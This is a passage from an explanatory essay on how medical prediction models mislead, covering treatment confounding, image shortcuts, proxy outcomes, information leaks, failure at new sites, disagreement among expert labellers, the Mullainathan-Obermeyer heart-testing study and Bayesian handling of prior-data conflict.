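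Even for asthma, she can't work out the corrected figure from the records. Deleting asthma from the inputs doesn't help either. If asthma were the only input, deleting it would make the model give all 1,000 patients the average risk of 10.4%, far below the 25% that asthmatics would face at home.

A better remedy is to test what happens when clinicians act on the predictions. Cooper and colleagues ruled out assigning patients to home or hospital at random, because some very ill people would end up at home. They suggested instead randomising which clinicians see the model's output and comparing how their patients fare. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which clinicians who had a mortality model's output used fewer hospital resources, with no adverse effect on patients' well-being. A model can therefore be useful even when it doesn't predict exactly what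 clinicians need to know, perhaps partly because they can keep a patient in hospital whatever it predicts.

The 2005 study also came closer to the right question. It included patients who had stayed at home, and it counted admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock as a bad outcome even if the patient survived. An asthmatic whom intensive care had rescued from respiratory failure would no longer look like a success story for asthma. (One whom doctors had sent there as a precaution still would.)

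The best neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, but 132 of those had been in hospital. The data still did not show how these 132 would have done at home. To estimate how safe the recommendations were, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that they would all have done just as well.

### Shortcuts in images

Treatment is only one source of misleading patterns. Dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with ink before they photograph or remove it. In a collection of such photographs, ink is more common around melanomas than around harmless moles, so a model can learn to treat it as a sign of cancer. A pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't part of the disease is called a *shortcut*.

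Winkler and colleagues tested how ink on the skin affects a neural network that was already on the market, in a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology*. They showed it 130 moles and melanomas, with and without ink around them. Of the 107 harmless moles, the network wrongly flagged 17 as melanomas without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, the network flagged 3. The moles were the same each time, so the extra false alarms must have come from the ink.

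An X-ray can also contain clues to which hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), used X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A neural network identified an X-ray's hospital correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every patient from the other hospital, would give an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

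Lasko and colleagues object to calling this cheating. They argue that a radiologist also wants to know who ordered the X-ray and why, and that a model cannot distinguish signs of disease from signs of how the hospital works unless someone builds the distinction in. They have a point, since information about how the hospital works does improve predictions as long as the hospital's practices stay the same.

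A model's use of the doctor's marks is still a problem when the two are supposed to check each other. If a dermatologist circles a mole because she is slightly worried, and the model classifies it as cancer because of the circle, the model's output repeats her worry with more confidence instead of providing a second opinion.

Both studies are old, and newer networks may handle ink better, but greater power doesn't remove the cause. Lasko and colleagues argue that a sufficiently powerful model with enough data can learn even more of a site's habits, such as what it means when a particular physician orders a test or the laboratory runs it on a weekend.

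### Cost in place of illness

In the asthma case, the model predicted death, which was the outcome doctors cared about. Sometimes a model predicts the wrong outcome. Ziad Obermeyer, the Berkeley professor mentioned earlier, studied a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

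Obermeyer and colleagues published the results in 2019 as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

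The researchers found the problem by comparing the number of illnesses among patients with the same score. Checking the model's cost predictions more carefully would not have exposed it, because those predictions were accurate. The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

A doctor could have been right every time she thought a patient was much sicker than the score implied, even though the model was doing exactly what its developers had trained it to do. But she might have attributed the difference to the model's general inaccuracy, because she couldn't tell from a single patient that it consistently erred in one direction.

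### Information recorded after the fact

An *information leak* occurs when the training data contain something that won't be available when people use the model. Lasko and colleagues give the example of a model meant to predict sepsis. If its inputs include the antibiotics that doctors gave for sepsis, it can "predict" the illness from the treatment. Even an identification number can leak information. If researchers collect data on the sick patients before the healthy ones and number them in order, a low number predicts disease.

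The pneumonia project had a less obvious version of this problem. Its models were meant to help doctors decide whether to admit a patient, so they should have used only what doctors knew at that moment. But the database that Cooper and colleagues used in 1997 recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. Someone who seemed fairly well on arrival and deteriorated the next day would look ill in the data from the start. The models therefore probably identified high-risk patients more accurately in the study than they would have in an emergency department.

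Information can also leak between the training and test data. The data for CheXNet, a well-known 2017 neural network for chest X-rays, was first split by image and not by patient, so X-rays of the same person could appear in both sets. Lasko and colleagues note that the network remained impressive after this was corrected, but still failed to work well at other sites.

The hardest leaks to spot come from doctors' own suspicions. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that warns of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). Its AUC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the formal definition of sepsis. When the researchers left out predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. The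 model had apparently relied on signs in the data that doctors already suspected sepsis.

### What happens at a new hospital

Lasko and colleagues trace the failure of medical models at new sites back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease. That model then failed on data from elsewhere. They define a "site" as a place at a particular time, so a model can also fail at the hospital where it was built if the hospital changes.

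The Epic sepsis model is a widely discussed recent case. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts for 18% of all stays.

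The change of hospital does not explain the whole drop. Lasko and colleagues point out that at least part of it arose because Wong's team had defined sepsis more carefully than Epic. A model trained to find patients who meet one definition will do worse at finding those who meet another. The leak that Kamran and colleagues found may also have contributed. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2022 that Epic was revising the model and advising hospitals to train it on their own records before using it, so Wong's figures describe an older version.

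Lasko and colleagues describe a study by De Fauw and colleagues of a system that used eye scans to decide whether a patient needed to see a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on scans from the type of machine used in training and 46% on scans from another type. The system had two parts. The first converted the raw scan into a map of the tissue layers in the eye, and the second used the map to decide on a referral. When the researchers retrained only the first part on scans from the new machine, the error rate on those scans fell to 3%. The problem had been in converting the new machine's scans into maps, and what the system had learned about eye disease still applied.

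Few models can be divided into separate parts so easily. The researchers knew the relevant tissue layers and could label them by hand, but nobody can label everything that affects what a hospital record contains. Lasko's team would like to divide other models in a similar way. They doubt that developers can simply remove whatever varies between hospitals, because nearly everything in a medical record does.

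### What produced this record?

Anyone who doubts a pattern can ask what produced the data and whether the pattern would hold if we acted on it, even if they can't interpret the model.

In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower risk of death. Doctors probably didn't order the test for patients who looked well, so the missing result reflects their judgement and doesn't itself lower the risk. If the hospital started testing everybody or stopped testing altogether, the pattern would disappear.

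Each fault has its own version of the questions, and usually a way to check the answer.

| Possible fault | What to ask | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment changed the outcome | What did doctors do for these patients that they would stop doing if they followed the model? | Let some clinicians see the output, chosen at random, and compare their patients with the others' |
| Shortcut | Is something in the image only because someone already suspected the answer? | Remove it and see whether the prediction changes |
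| Proxy | Why did anyone record the number that the model predicts? | Compare patients with the same score on the outcome that matters |
| Information leak | Did anyone know this when the decision had to be made? | Remove everything recorded later and test again |
| New site | Which machines, definitions and habits are different here? | Run the model on local patients before anyone acts on it |

The expert who objects may not be the person who can explain what the data hide. A physician knows why asthmatics go to intensive care, but may need a records clerk to explain what a database column means.

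The chest-pain pattern may be an example. Caruana explains it by supposing that people with a history of chest pain are already under medical care and get help quickly. But his team's list of inputs has "history of chest pain" where the list Cooper and colleagues published for the same patients in 1997 has "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing in that pneumonia itself often causes. If the two entries are the same variable, these patients may have had no history of heart trouble. They may have done better because the pain sent them to a doctor early, or because it tends to accompany a less deadly kind of pneumonia. In either case, the model's lower risk estimate might be partly right even for patients at home.

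## When do the data show something the expert misses?

The doctors in the pneumonia project knew something that the records left out. Sometimes records or images instead contain something that experts have overlooked. This is hard to show if the same experts supplied the answers that count as correct.

Suppose a radiologist labels 1,000 scans as cancer or no cancer and gets 900 right. A perfect model would agree with her about those 900 and disagree about the other 100. If her labels are the reference standard, the perfect model would score 90%, while she and any model that copied all her labels, including the mistakes, would score 100%. A model that is right about 95% of the scans, with mistakes unrelated to hers, would score 86%.

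Scoring a model against her labels therefore can't show that it is better than she is, even when it is. Dawes's formulas could outdo the experts they copied because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many cases. Consistent mistakes don't cancel out, so if she always overlooks one kind of tumour, a model trained on her labels will learn to overlook it too.

Researchers often claim that their models match specialists, mostly on weak evidence. Healthcare in Europe, a medical news site, describes a review by Nagendran and colleagues of 81 studies that compared deep learning with clinicians. In 61 of them, the researchers claimed that the model did at least as well as the clinicians. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in their design could have distorted the results.

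### How much specialists disagree

Specialists disagree most about borderline cases. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore and colleagues asked 115 American pathologists to read slides of breast tissue and compared their answers with the consensus of three experts. About 75% of the readings matched overall, with 96% matching for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it). Before the three experts discussed the slides, they had all agreed on only 75% of them.

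Two doctors can disagree because they see different things or because they need different levels of certainty to make a diagnosis. Even if both think a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, one may diagnose it and the other may not. Health economists have usually attributed disagreements between doctors to such differences in preference or style. An article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes a study of more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases that suggests differences in skill also matter.

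Differences in skill and in diagnostic threshold are hard to separate, because a radiologist who knows she often misses pneumonia may sensibly diagnose it more readily. If doctors are equally skilled, averaging their labels to make a reference standard gives a compromise between their thresholds, but if one doctor is much better than the rest, averaging discards some of what she saw.

### Settling the disputed labels

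Members of a panel can settle disputed labels by grading the images separately and then discussing the ones they disagree on. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) used a panel of retina specialists this way in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy*. The panel decided how severe each retinal photograph showed the diabetic retinopathy to be, which is eye damage from diabetes.

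Measured against the panel, a majority vote of ophthalmologists missed about 16% of the cases that were at least moderately severe, while a neural network missed about 3%. The network also raised more false alarms, on about 8% of milder or healthy cases compared with 2% for the ophthalmologists. It could outperform the ophthalmologists at finding disease because a more specialised group, the retina specialists, had set the standard. The comparison can't reveal anything the retina specialists missed. A senior or confident panel member may also persuade the others during discussion, even when wrong.

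In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*). Their method uses the current best guess at the correct answers to estimate how often each rater is wrong, then uses those error rates to update the probability of each possible answer for each case. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

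In an invented example, three radiologists, Adams, Baker and Clark, each read the same 1,000 scans. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that half the scans show cancer and that each radiologist misses cancers as often as she raises false alarms. (The full method estimates all of these quantities separately.)

| | Scans | Chance the majority is right, first estimate | Chance the majority is right, final estimate |
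|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 490 | over 99% | 99% |
| Only Adams differs | 90 | 67% | 60% |
| Only Baker differs | 90 | 67% | 60% |
| Only Clark differs | 330 | 98% | 98% |

If we start by treating the majority's answer as correct, Adams and Baker are each wrong about 9% of the scans and Clark is wrong about 33%.

Next we work out how likely the majority is to be right about each scan. When only Adams differs, either she is wrong and the other two are right, or she is right and they are both wrong. The relative chances are

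- Adams wrong, Baker and Clark right: 0.09 × 0.91 × 0.67 ≈ 0.055
- Adams right, Baker and Clark wrong: 0.91 × 0.09 × 0.33 ≈ 0.027

so the majority is right with probability 0.055 / (0.055 + 0.027), or about 67%. Now we estimate the error rates again, but count Adams as wrong in only 67% of those scans instead of all of them. Clark's error rate rises to about 39%, which makes her support worth less in the next round. The rates eventually settle at 10% for Adams, 10% for Baker and 40% for Clark.

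A simple majority vote would have marked Adams wrong on all 90 scans where no one else agreed with her, although she was probably right about 36 of them.

Researchers can also enter a model as a fourth rater, and it may turn out to have a lower error rate than any of the people. But the method assumes that, among cases with the same correct answer, one rater's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes the same one. All three radiologists can easily miss the same faint tumour. The method would then put the chance that the scan is clear at around 99%, and a model that flagged the tumour would look wrong. A model trained on these radiologists' labels also breaks the assumption, because it has learned their mistakes.

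### Outcomes that the experts don't decide

To expose a mistake that all the experts share, researchers need an outcome that the experts don't decide. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right about a scan, but a pathologist has to read the tissue, and Elmore's results show how unreliable that reading can be for borderline cases. Doctors usually take a biopsy only when somebody suspects cancer, so patients nobody suspected usually have no biopsy label.

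Following patients for a year or two after a scan reveals some of the cancers that nobody suspected. It doesn't show whether those cancers were visible on the scan, since a tumour found two years later may not have been there at the time.

The patient is the best source for some questions, such as how much a knee hurts, though pain can also depend on stress and other things outside the knee.

### Pain that the X-ray grade did not explain

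Black Americans with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Something outside the knee may make their pain worse, or the grade that radiologists give the X-ray may leave out a source of pain inside the knee. The standard grade runs from 0 to 4, and doctors developed it decades ago in white British populations.

A team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson tested the second explanation in 2021. They trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray, how much pain the patient had reported. They had data on 4,172 patients and kept 1,295 for the test. Reported pain was the network's main target, but the team also trained it to reproduce the grade and 18 other radiological findings, hoping to steer it towards medically meaningful features. The network was therefore not completely independent of the radiologists.

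On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The difference was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologists' grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network score, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network score for 43%. The network score also explained more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grade did.

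| Gap in pain between | Share explained by the radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Patients with lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The model kept most of its advantage at new sites, where many medical models do much worse. The team trained it on patients from four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each site had been the test site. On average, the model explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade.

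The radiologists may have graded the knees correctly. They graded visible damage on a scale they didn't choose, and other people then treated the grade as a full account of what in a knee can hurt. The network is also a poor guide to any one patient's pain. Its score explained 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade, so neither would justify telling a patient that her knee can't hurt as much as she says.

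The grade still matters for treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. If the network's score replaced the grade in a simple rule for who might qualify for surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that met the rule would rise from 11% to 22%. We don't know whether surgery would help these additional patients. We also don't know exactly what the network uses, although the 19 findings that radiologists already record account for 73% of the variation in its score.

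### Signals that nobody can see

Neural networks can also find things in medical images that no specialist would think to look for. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on retinal photographs from more than 280,000 patients. It could distinguish men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists had looked at such photographs for generations without knowing that they could reveal a patient's sex.

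This result is striking but has little medical use by itself, since the clinic already knows the patient's sex. An accurate prediction shows that the image contains information about the thing predicted, but not that the information concerns a disease or adds to what the doctor already knows. The same researchers also tried to predict who would have a heart attack or another major cardiac event within five years. The network's AUC was 0.70, no better than the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator that uses facts such as age and blood pressure. The network may have got much of its accuracy by estimating the patient's age, which is already in the clinic's records.

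Race is a more worrying example. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't do, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Body mass index did not explain the networks' accuracy, and they still succeeded on images filtered so heavily that people could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

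Some of the signal may come from how staff take and process the images rather than from the body. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), William Lotter showed that these factors affect what such networks predict. Whatever the signal's source, a model could use it as a shortcut. If doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in Black patients, for example, a model trained on their diagnoses could learn to give Black patients lower risk scores, and nobody looking at the X-ray would notice.

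The knee network might also have relied on race. If it had partly learned to recognise Black patients and predict more pain for them, its score would explain some of the racial gap without revealing anything about their knees. Pierson's team found that the score still predicted pain after they accounted for race, income and education. The score therefore reflects more than race, but it could still partly reflect race.

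In a more informative experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn to associate signs of race with more pain. It still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap, about 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on mixed samples of the same size explained about 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team attributes the difference to the diversity of the training data, and a network may indeed fail to learn about kinds of damage that are rare in its data. Part of the difference could also come from the mixed-sample networks recognising race. Whichever explanation is right, the result without Black patients shows that the radiologists' grade misses something in these knees.

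### Who gets tested for a heart attack?

A network that reads X-rays can be compared with a radiologist on the same images. Doctors in an emergency department also choose which patients to test, so researchers evaluating those choices face the problem of selective labels. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) is the most thorough attempt to deal with this problem, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published a version of the study in 2022.

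The study used records of 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors there had to decide which patients to test for a new blockage in the arteries of the heart. They could send a patient for a stress test, which makes the heart work harder under monitoring, or for catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries and looks for a blockage with X-rays. A cardiologist who finds one can open it with a stent, a small metal tube. Catheterisation carries risks, including stroke and kidney failure, so testing everybody would do harm.

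The model predicted whether a test would lead to a stent or a bypass operation within ten days of the visit. This outcome could be observed only in patients who were tested. The inputs were 16,405 facts about each patient, including diagnoses and laboratory results from the past two years and the symptom recorded on arrival. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out everything that staff learned later in the visit, so the treating doctor's suspicions could not influence the prediction. They evaluated the model on patients they had kept out of training.

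**Over-testing.** Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to treatment. On average, testing cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, which is good value by the common American threshold of $150,000. But the results varied widely with predicted risk. Only 1% of tested patients in the lowest-risk tenth needed treatment, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. Tests cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved in the lowest-risk fifth and about $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. By the $150,000 threshold, the hospital could have dropped 62% of its tests.

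Even in the highest-risk group, doctors tested only 38% of patients. This may be serious under-testing, or the untested patients may have looked healthier in ways that the model's inputs did not record. The model cannot easily distinguish the two, because it learned from patients whom doctors had chosen to test.

The high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested looked healthier than the model predicted. Tests on the held-out patients had found 266 blockages that needed treatment. If the model's predictions were correct, testing the untested high-risk patients would find another 2,738, which is implausible. For some patients, the researchers also had the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity that the doctor had seen but the model had not been given. Adding the ECG lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, and for every one of the highest-risk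 patients whom doctors had not tested.

So the doctors did have useful private information. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar finding about patients with gut bleeding. Physicians' decisions about whom to admit appeared to reflect information that a standard screening tool lacked, even though the tool was arguably more accurate overall.

So Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the model only to pick out groups of untested patients worth checking, not to determine which patients had blockages. They then counted late diagnoses of heart attack, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths among those patients over the next 30 days. Widely used clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such events exceeds 2%.

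Among all untested patients, the rate was 1.1%, so the decision not to test was right for most of them. The rate was about 8% in the two highest-risk groups out of ten, which contained just under 1% of the untested patients.

The doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. Even then, a doctor who suspected a heart attack would order an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. The researchers therefore looked separately at high-risk patients who had not had one. Their rate of such events was 4.3%, lower than 8% but still more than twice the threshold. Among those who had not had the usual blood test for heart damage, the rate was 6.6%.

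### A comparison that chance arranged

The nurses who first assess patients can influence whether a doctor orders a test, for instance by mentioning that someone with chest pain was sweating. Doctors therefore order more tests on some shifts than on others, and patients don't choose their shift. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived at the same hour on the same day of the week, but during shifts with different testing rates.

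Comparing deaths across shifts avoids having to guess what a test would have found in an untested patient, because deaths are recorded whether or not a patient was tested. If the patients on different shifts are similar, and the shifts differ only in how much they test, any difference in deaths comes from testing. The patients did look similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease, though their predicted risk differed very slightly.

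On average, arriving during a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to a patient's health. For patients in the highest-risk fifth, it lowered the chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. The researchers conclude that doctors were failing to test people who would have benefited.

The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. By one of the researchers' measures, 5.8% of the highest-risk patients were tested during low-testing shifts and 32.3% during high-testing shifts, so the additional tests reached about 27 in every 100 of these patients. To cut deaths in the whole group by a third, those 27 would have had to include at least a third of the people who were going to die, even if testing saved all of them. Yet in their cost calculations, the researchers assume that treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by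 only a quarter. By another of their measures, testing rates differed much less between shifts, at about 17% and 20% on a typical Monday evening, which makes the size of the effect even harder to believe.

The estimate may be too high by chance. Shifts with high testing rates may also have given better care in other ways, such as watching worrying patients more closely. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care should have helped lower-risk patients too. That is reasonable, but closer attention would probably help the sickest patients most.

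The number of missing tests is also uncertain. Under the researchers' most cautious assumptions, the hospital should have added tests equal to 15.6% of those it already did, and under looser ones 99.5%. They repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million visits by patients in Medicare, the American insurance programme that mainly covers older people, and again found both over-testing (about 53% of tests) and under-testing (equal to at least 18%). But the insurance records had no ECGs or shift times, so they can't be used to resolve the doubts about frailty or the effect on deaths.

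### What the doctors overlooked

The researchers fitted models of varying complexity to see which best matched the doctors' decisions. The model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while predicting who needed treatment took 224. The doctors used about 49 variables fairly well, but seemed to neglect many others that each mattered a little.

Doctors also gave too much weight to textbook signs. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. Doctors gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs, which take more effort to interpret.

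Dawes and Meehl thought that clinicians predict less accurately than simple formulas partly because they make too many exceptions. Here the doctors' approach was apparently too simple. Both can be true, since a person can ignore hundreds of small clues and still be misled by one vivid one. But a hospital can't fix the problem just by telling doctors to follow a few simple rules more strictly, because such rules leave out the variables that contain the missing information.

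Telling doctors to test less would not work well either. Shifts with low testing rates cut the useful tests along with the useless ones.

### Was it a fair contest?

One objection to the study is that the model had feedback the doctors never got. If an emergency physician sends a patient home and he has a heart attack three weeks later, he may go to another hospital or die at home, and she may never find out. The researchers had death records for everyone. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, we shouldn't expect reliable intuition from someone who had no chance to learn from her mistakes.

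This objection is a good reason not to blame the doctors, and it suggests another remedy, telling them what happened to their patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that more experienced physicians matched tests to risk somewhat better, so doctors may learn from the feedback they get. But explaining why the doctors missed the risk gives no reason to doubt that they missed it, and an undetected blockage is equally dangerous to the patient whatever the explanation.

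A second objection is that medical records already contain doctors' expertise. When a doctor orders an unusual test, the order shows that she is worried. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how much a model can learn from such decisions. They used 42.9 million hospital stays and gave their model basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus a list of what the hospital charged for on the first day. The list showed that a patient had a blood test, but not what the result was.

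The model predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.89. A published model that used full records, including test results and doctors' notes, had reached 0.95. The two models used data from different hospitals, so the comparison is rough, but it seems that most of the accuracy could be achieved using what doctors did, without any direct measurement of the patient's body. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that a model like this may be "looking over clinician's shoulders" and reflecting what the clinician already suspects.

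The heart attack model avoids the most direct form of this problem because it used nothing that the treating doctor did during the visit. It still depended on other doctors, because its inputs included their diagnoses from the previous two years, and it learned what a blockage looks like from patients whom emergency doctors had decided to test and cardiologists had decided to treat. The study therefore doesn't show that a model could have done this without doctors, but it does suggest that the records contained warnings the doctor on duty didn't use, even if some came from her colleagues.

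The evidence for over-testing is the least affected by the two objections. It comes entirely from patients who had the test, so it requires no guesses about untested patients. Tests on low-risk patients rarely led to treatment, whatever the doctors had noticed about those patients. The 62% figure is less certain, because it depends on how much treatment helps and leaves out the value of a negative result, which may reassure a patient or prompt the doctor to look for another cause.

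The evidence for under-testing is weaker but still fairly good. Some patients whom doctors had apparently never suspected of heart trouble went on to have heart attacks or die at rates well above the guideline threshold. Some of those deaths may have had other causes, and testing wouldn't have saved all the other patients. A randomised trial like the one the pneumonia researchers suggested could show how many patients testing would save.

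## How should prior knowledge enter a learned model, and how much should it weigh?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer could compare the doctors' judgement with outcomes from hundreds of thousands of emergency visits. Most hospitals have far fewer records of the outcome they want to predict, so model builders have to decide how much weight to give experts' beliefs relative to the data.

### Adding belief to data

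Suppose surgeons believe that 10% of patients get an infection after a certain operation, and they are as sure of this as if they had followed 100 patients and seen 10 infections. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(10, 90), a probability distribution over the possible risks, with a mean of 10% and about 95% of its probability between 5% and 17%. The hospital then follows 100 new patients, and 30 get an infection.

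*Bayesian updating* combines a prior with data to give a *posterior*, the distribution of belief after seeing the data. With a Beta prior, the calculation is simple addition. The surgeons' 10 infections and the hospital's 30 make 40, out of 200 patients in all, so the posterior is Beta(40, 160) and its mean is

(10 + 30) / (100 + 100) = 20%.

The answer falls halfway between 10% and 30% because the belief and the data each count as 100 patients. If the surgeons' belief had counted as only 20 patients, the answer would have been 27%. If the hospital had instead seen 3,000 infections in 10,000 patients, the answer would have been 29.8%, and the surgeons' belief would hardly have mattered.

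The American drug regulator, the FDA, has accepted this kind of calculation. Its draft guideline *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections. The agency approved Rebyota in 2022 after a final trial whose main analysis formally included the results of an earlier, smaller trial.

A compromise makes sense when chance could explain the gap between belief and data. It makes less sense in the surgeons' case. The posterior puts 95% of its weight between about 15% and 26%, a range that contains neither 10% nor 30%. That range is slightly narrower than the surgeons' original one, and also narrower than the range from the data alone, even though the two sources contradict each other.

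### How surprising were the data?

Before accepting the 20%, the hospital can ask how probable its data were if the surgeons' prior was right. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, proposed a check of this kind. Imagine drawing a risk at random from the surgeons' distribution, following 100 patients who have that risk, and counting the infections. The probability of counting exactly *y* infections is

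*m*(*y*) = C(100, *y*) × B(10 + *y*, 190 − *y*) / B(10, 90),

where C(100, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* patients from 100 and B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes. The check adds up *m*(*y*) for every count that is no more probable than the one the hospital observed.

For 30 infections, the total is about 0.00016, or 1 in 6,000, which already allows for the surgeons' uncertainty. If they had been certain that the risk was exactly 10%, the chance of 30 or more infections would have been about 1 in 40 million.

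Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, refined the method and gave a similar example. Under a Beta(5, 20) prior, which centres on 20%, 9 events in 10 trials give a value of 0.000117, a clear conflict, while 1 event in 10 gives 0.74, which indicates no conflict.

Box's check matters most when a strong prior could decide the result alone. Theimer (2022), in *Bayesian Model Checking*, imagines a system that must work more than 90% of the time, and an analyst who starts from Beta(99, 1), a strong belief that it nearly always works. In 80 trials the system works 85% of the time. The posterior still doesn't lead the analyst to reject the system, but Box's check flags the prior.

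A prior that expresses someone's honest belief is arguably no less honest after a surprising result. Evans and Moshonov accept that an analyst may keep her prior after finding a conflict, but they think people who use her results should know about the conflict. Box (1982) went further and argued that updating alone can't fully criticize a model, because it takes the model as given.

### A prior that can give way

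Once the hospital has found a conflict, it could replace the surgeons' prior with a weaker one. But an analyst who chooses the replacement after seeing the data may pick whichever prior gives the answer she wanted. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes one way to avoid this. The analyst prepares a series of fallback priors in advance and moves along it until the conflict disappears.

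Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, built the fallback into the prior itself. Their *robust mixture prior* is a weighted average of an informative prior and a vague one. Suppose the hospital gives 80% of the weight to the surgeons' Beta(10, 90) and 20% to a uniform prior, under which every risk from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After the data come in, each part's weight changes according to how probable it made them:

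new weight on the surgeons = 0.8 × *m*₁ / (0.8 × *m*₁ + 0.2 × *m*₀).

Here *m*₁ is the probability of exactly 30 infections under the surgeons' prior, about 0.00007, and *m*₀ is the probability under the uniform prior, 1/101 or about 0.0099. The weight on the surgeons' prior falls from 80% to about 3%. The posterior mean is 20% under the surgeons' prior and 30.4% under the uniform prior, so the combined estimate is 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 30.4%, or about 30%.

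If the data agree with the surgeons, they gain weight instead.

| Infections in 100 patients | Estimate from the plain update | Surgeons' weight afterwards | Estimate from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 97% | 10% |
| 20 | 15% | 76% | 16% |
| 25 | 17.5% | 27% | 23% |
| 30 | 20% | 3% | 30% |

The prior's weight declines gradually as the data disagree with it more, with no threshold where conflict begins. *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, a guide from NIBR, the research arm of the drug company Novartis, uses "prior–data conflict" as shorthand for a continuum of tension between the two.

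Someone still has to choose the starting weight of 80%. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) treats the weight on the vague part as the analyst's scepticism about the informative part. In the surgeons' case, the exact figure matters little unless it is extreme. If the surgeons' weight started at 50%, it would fall below 1%. It would have to start at 99% to stay as high as about 41%, and the estimate would then be 26%.

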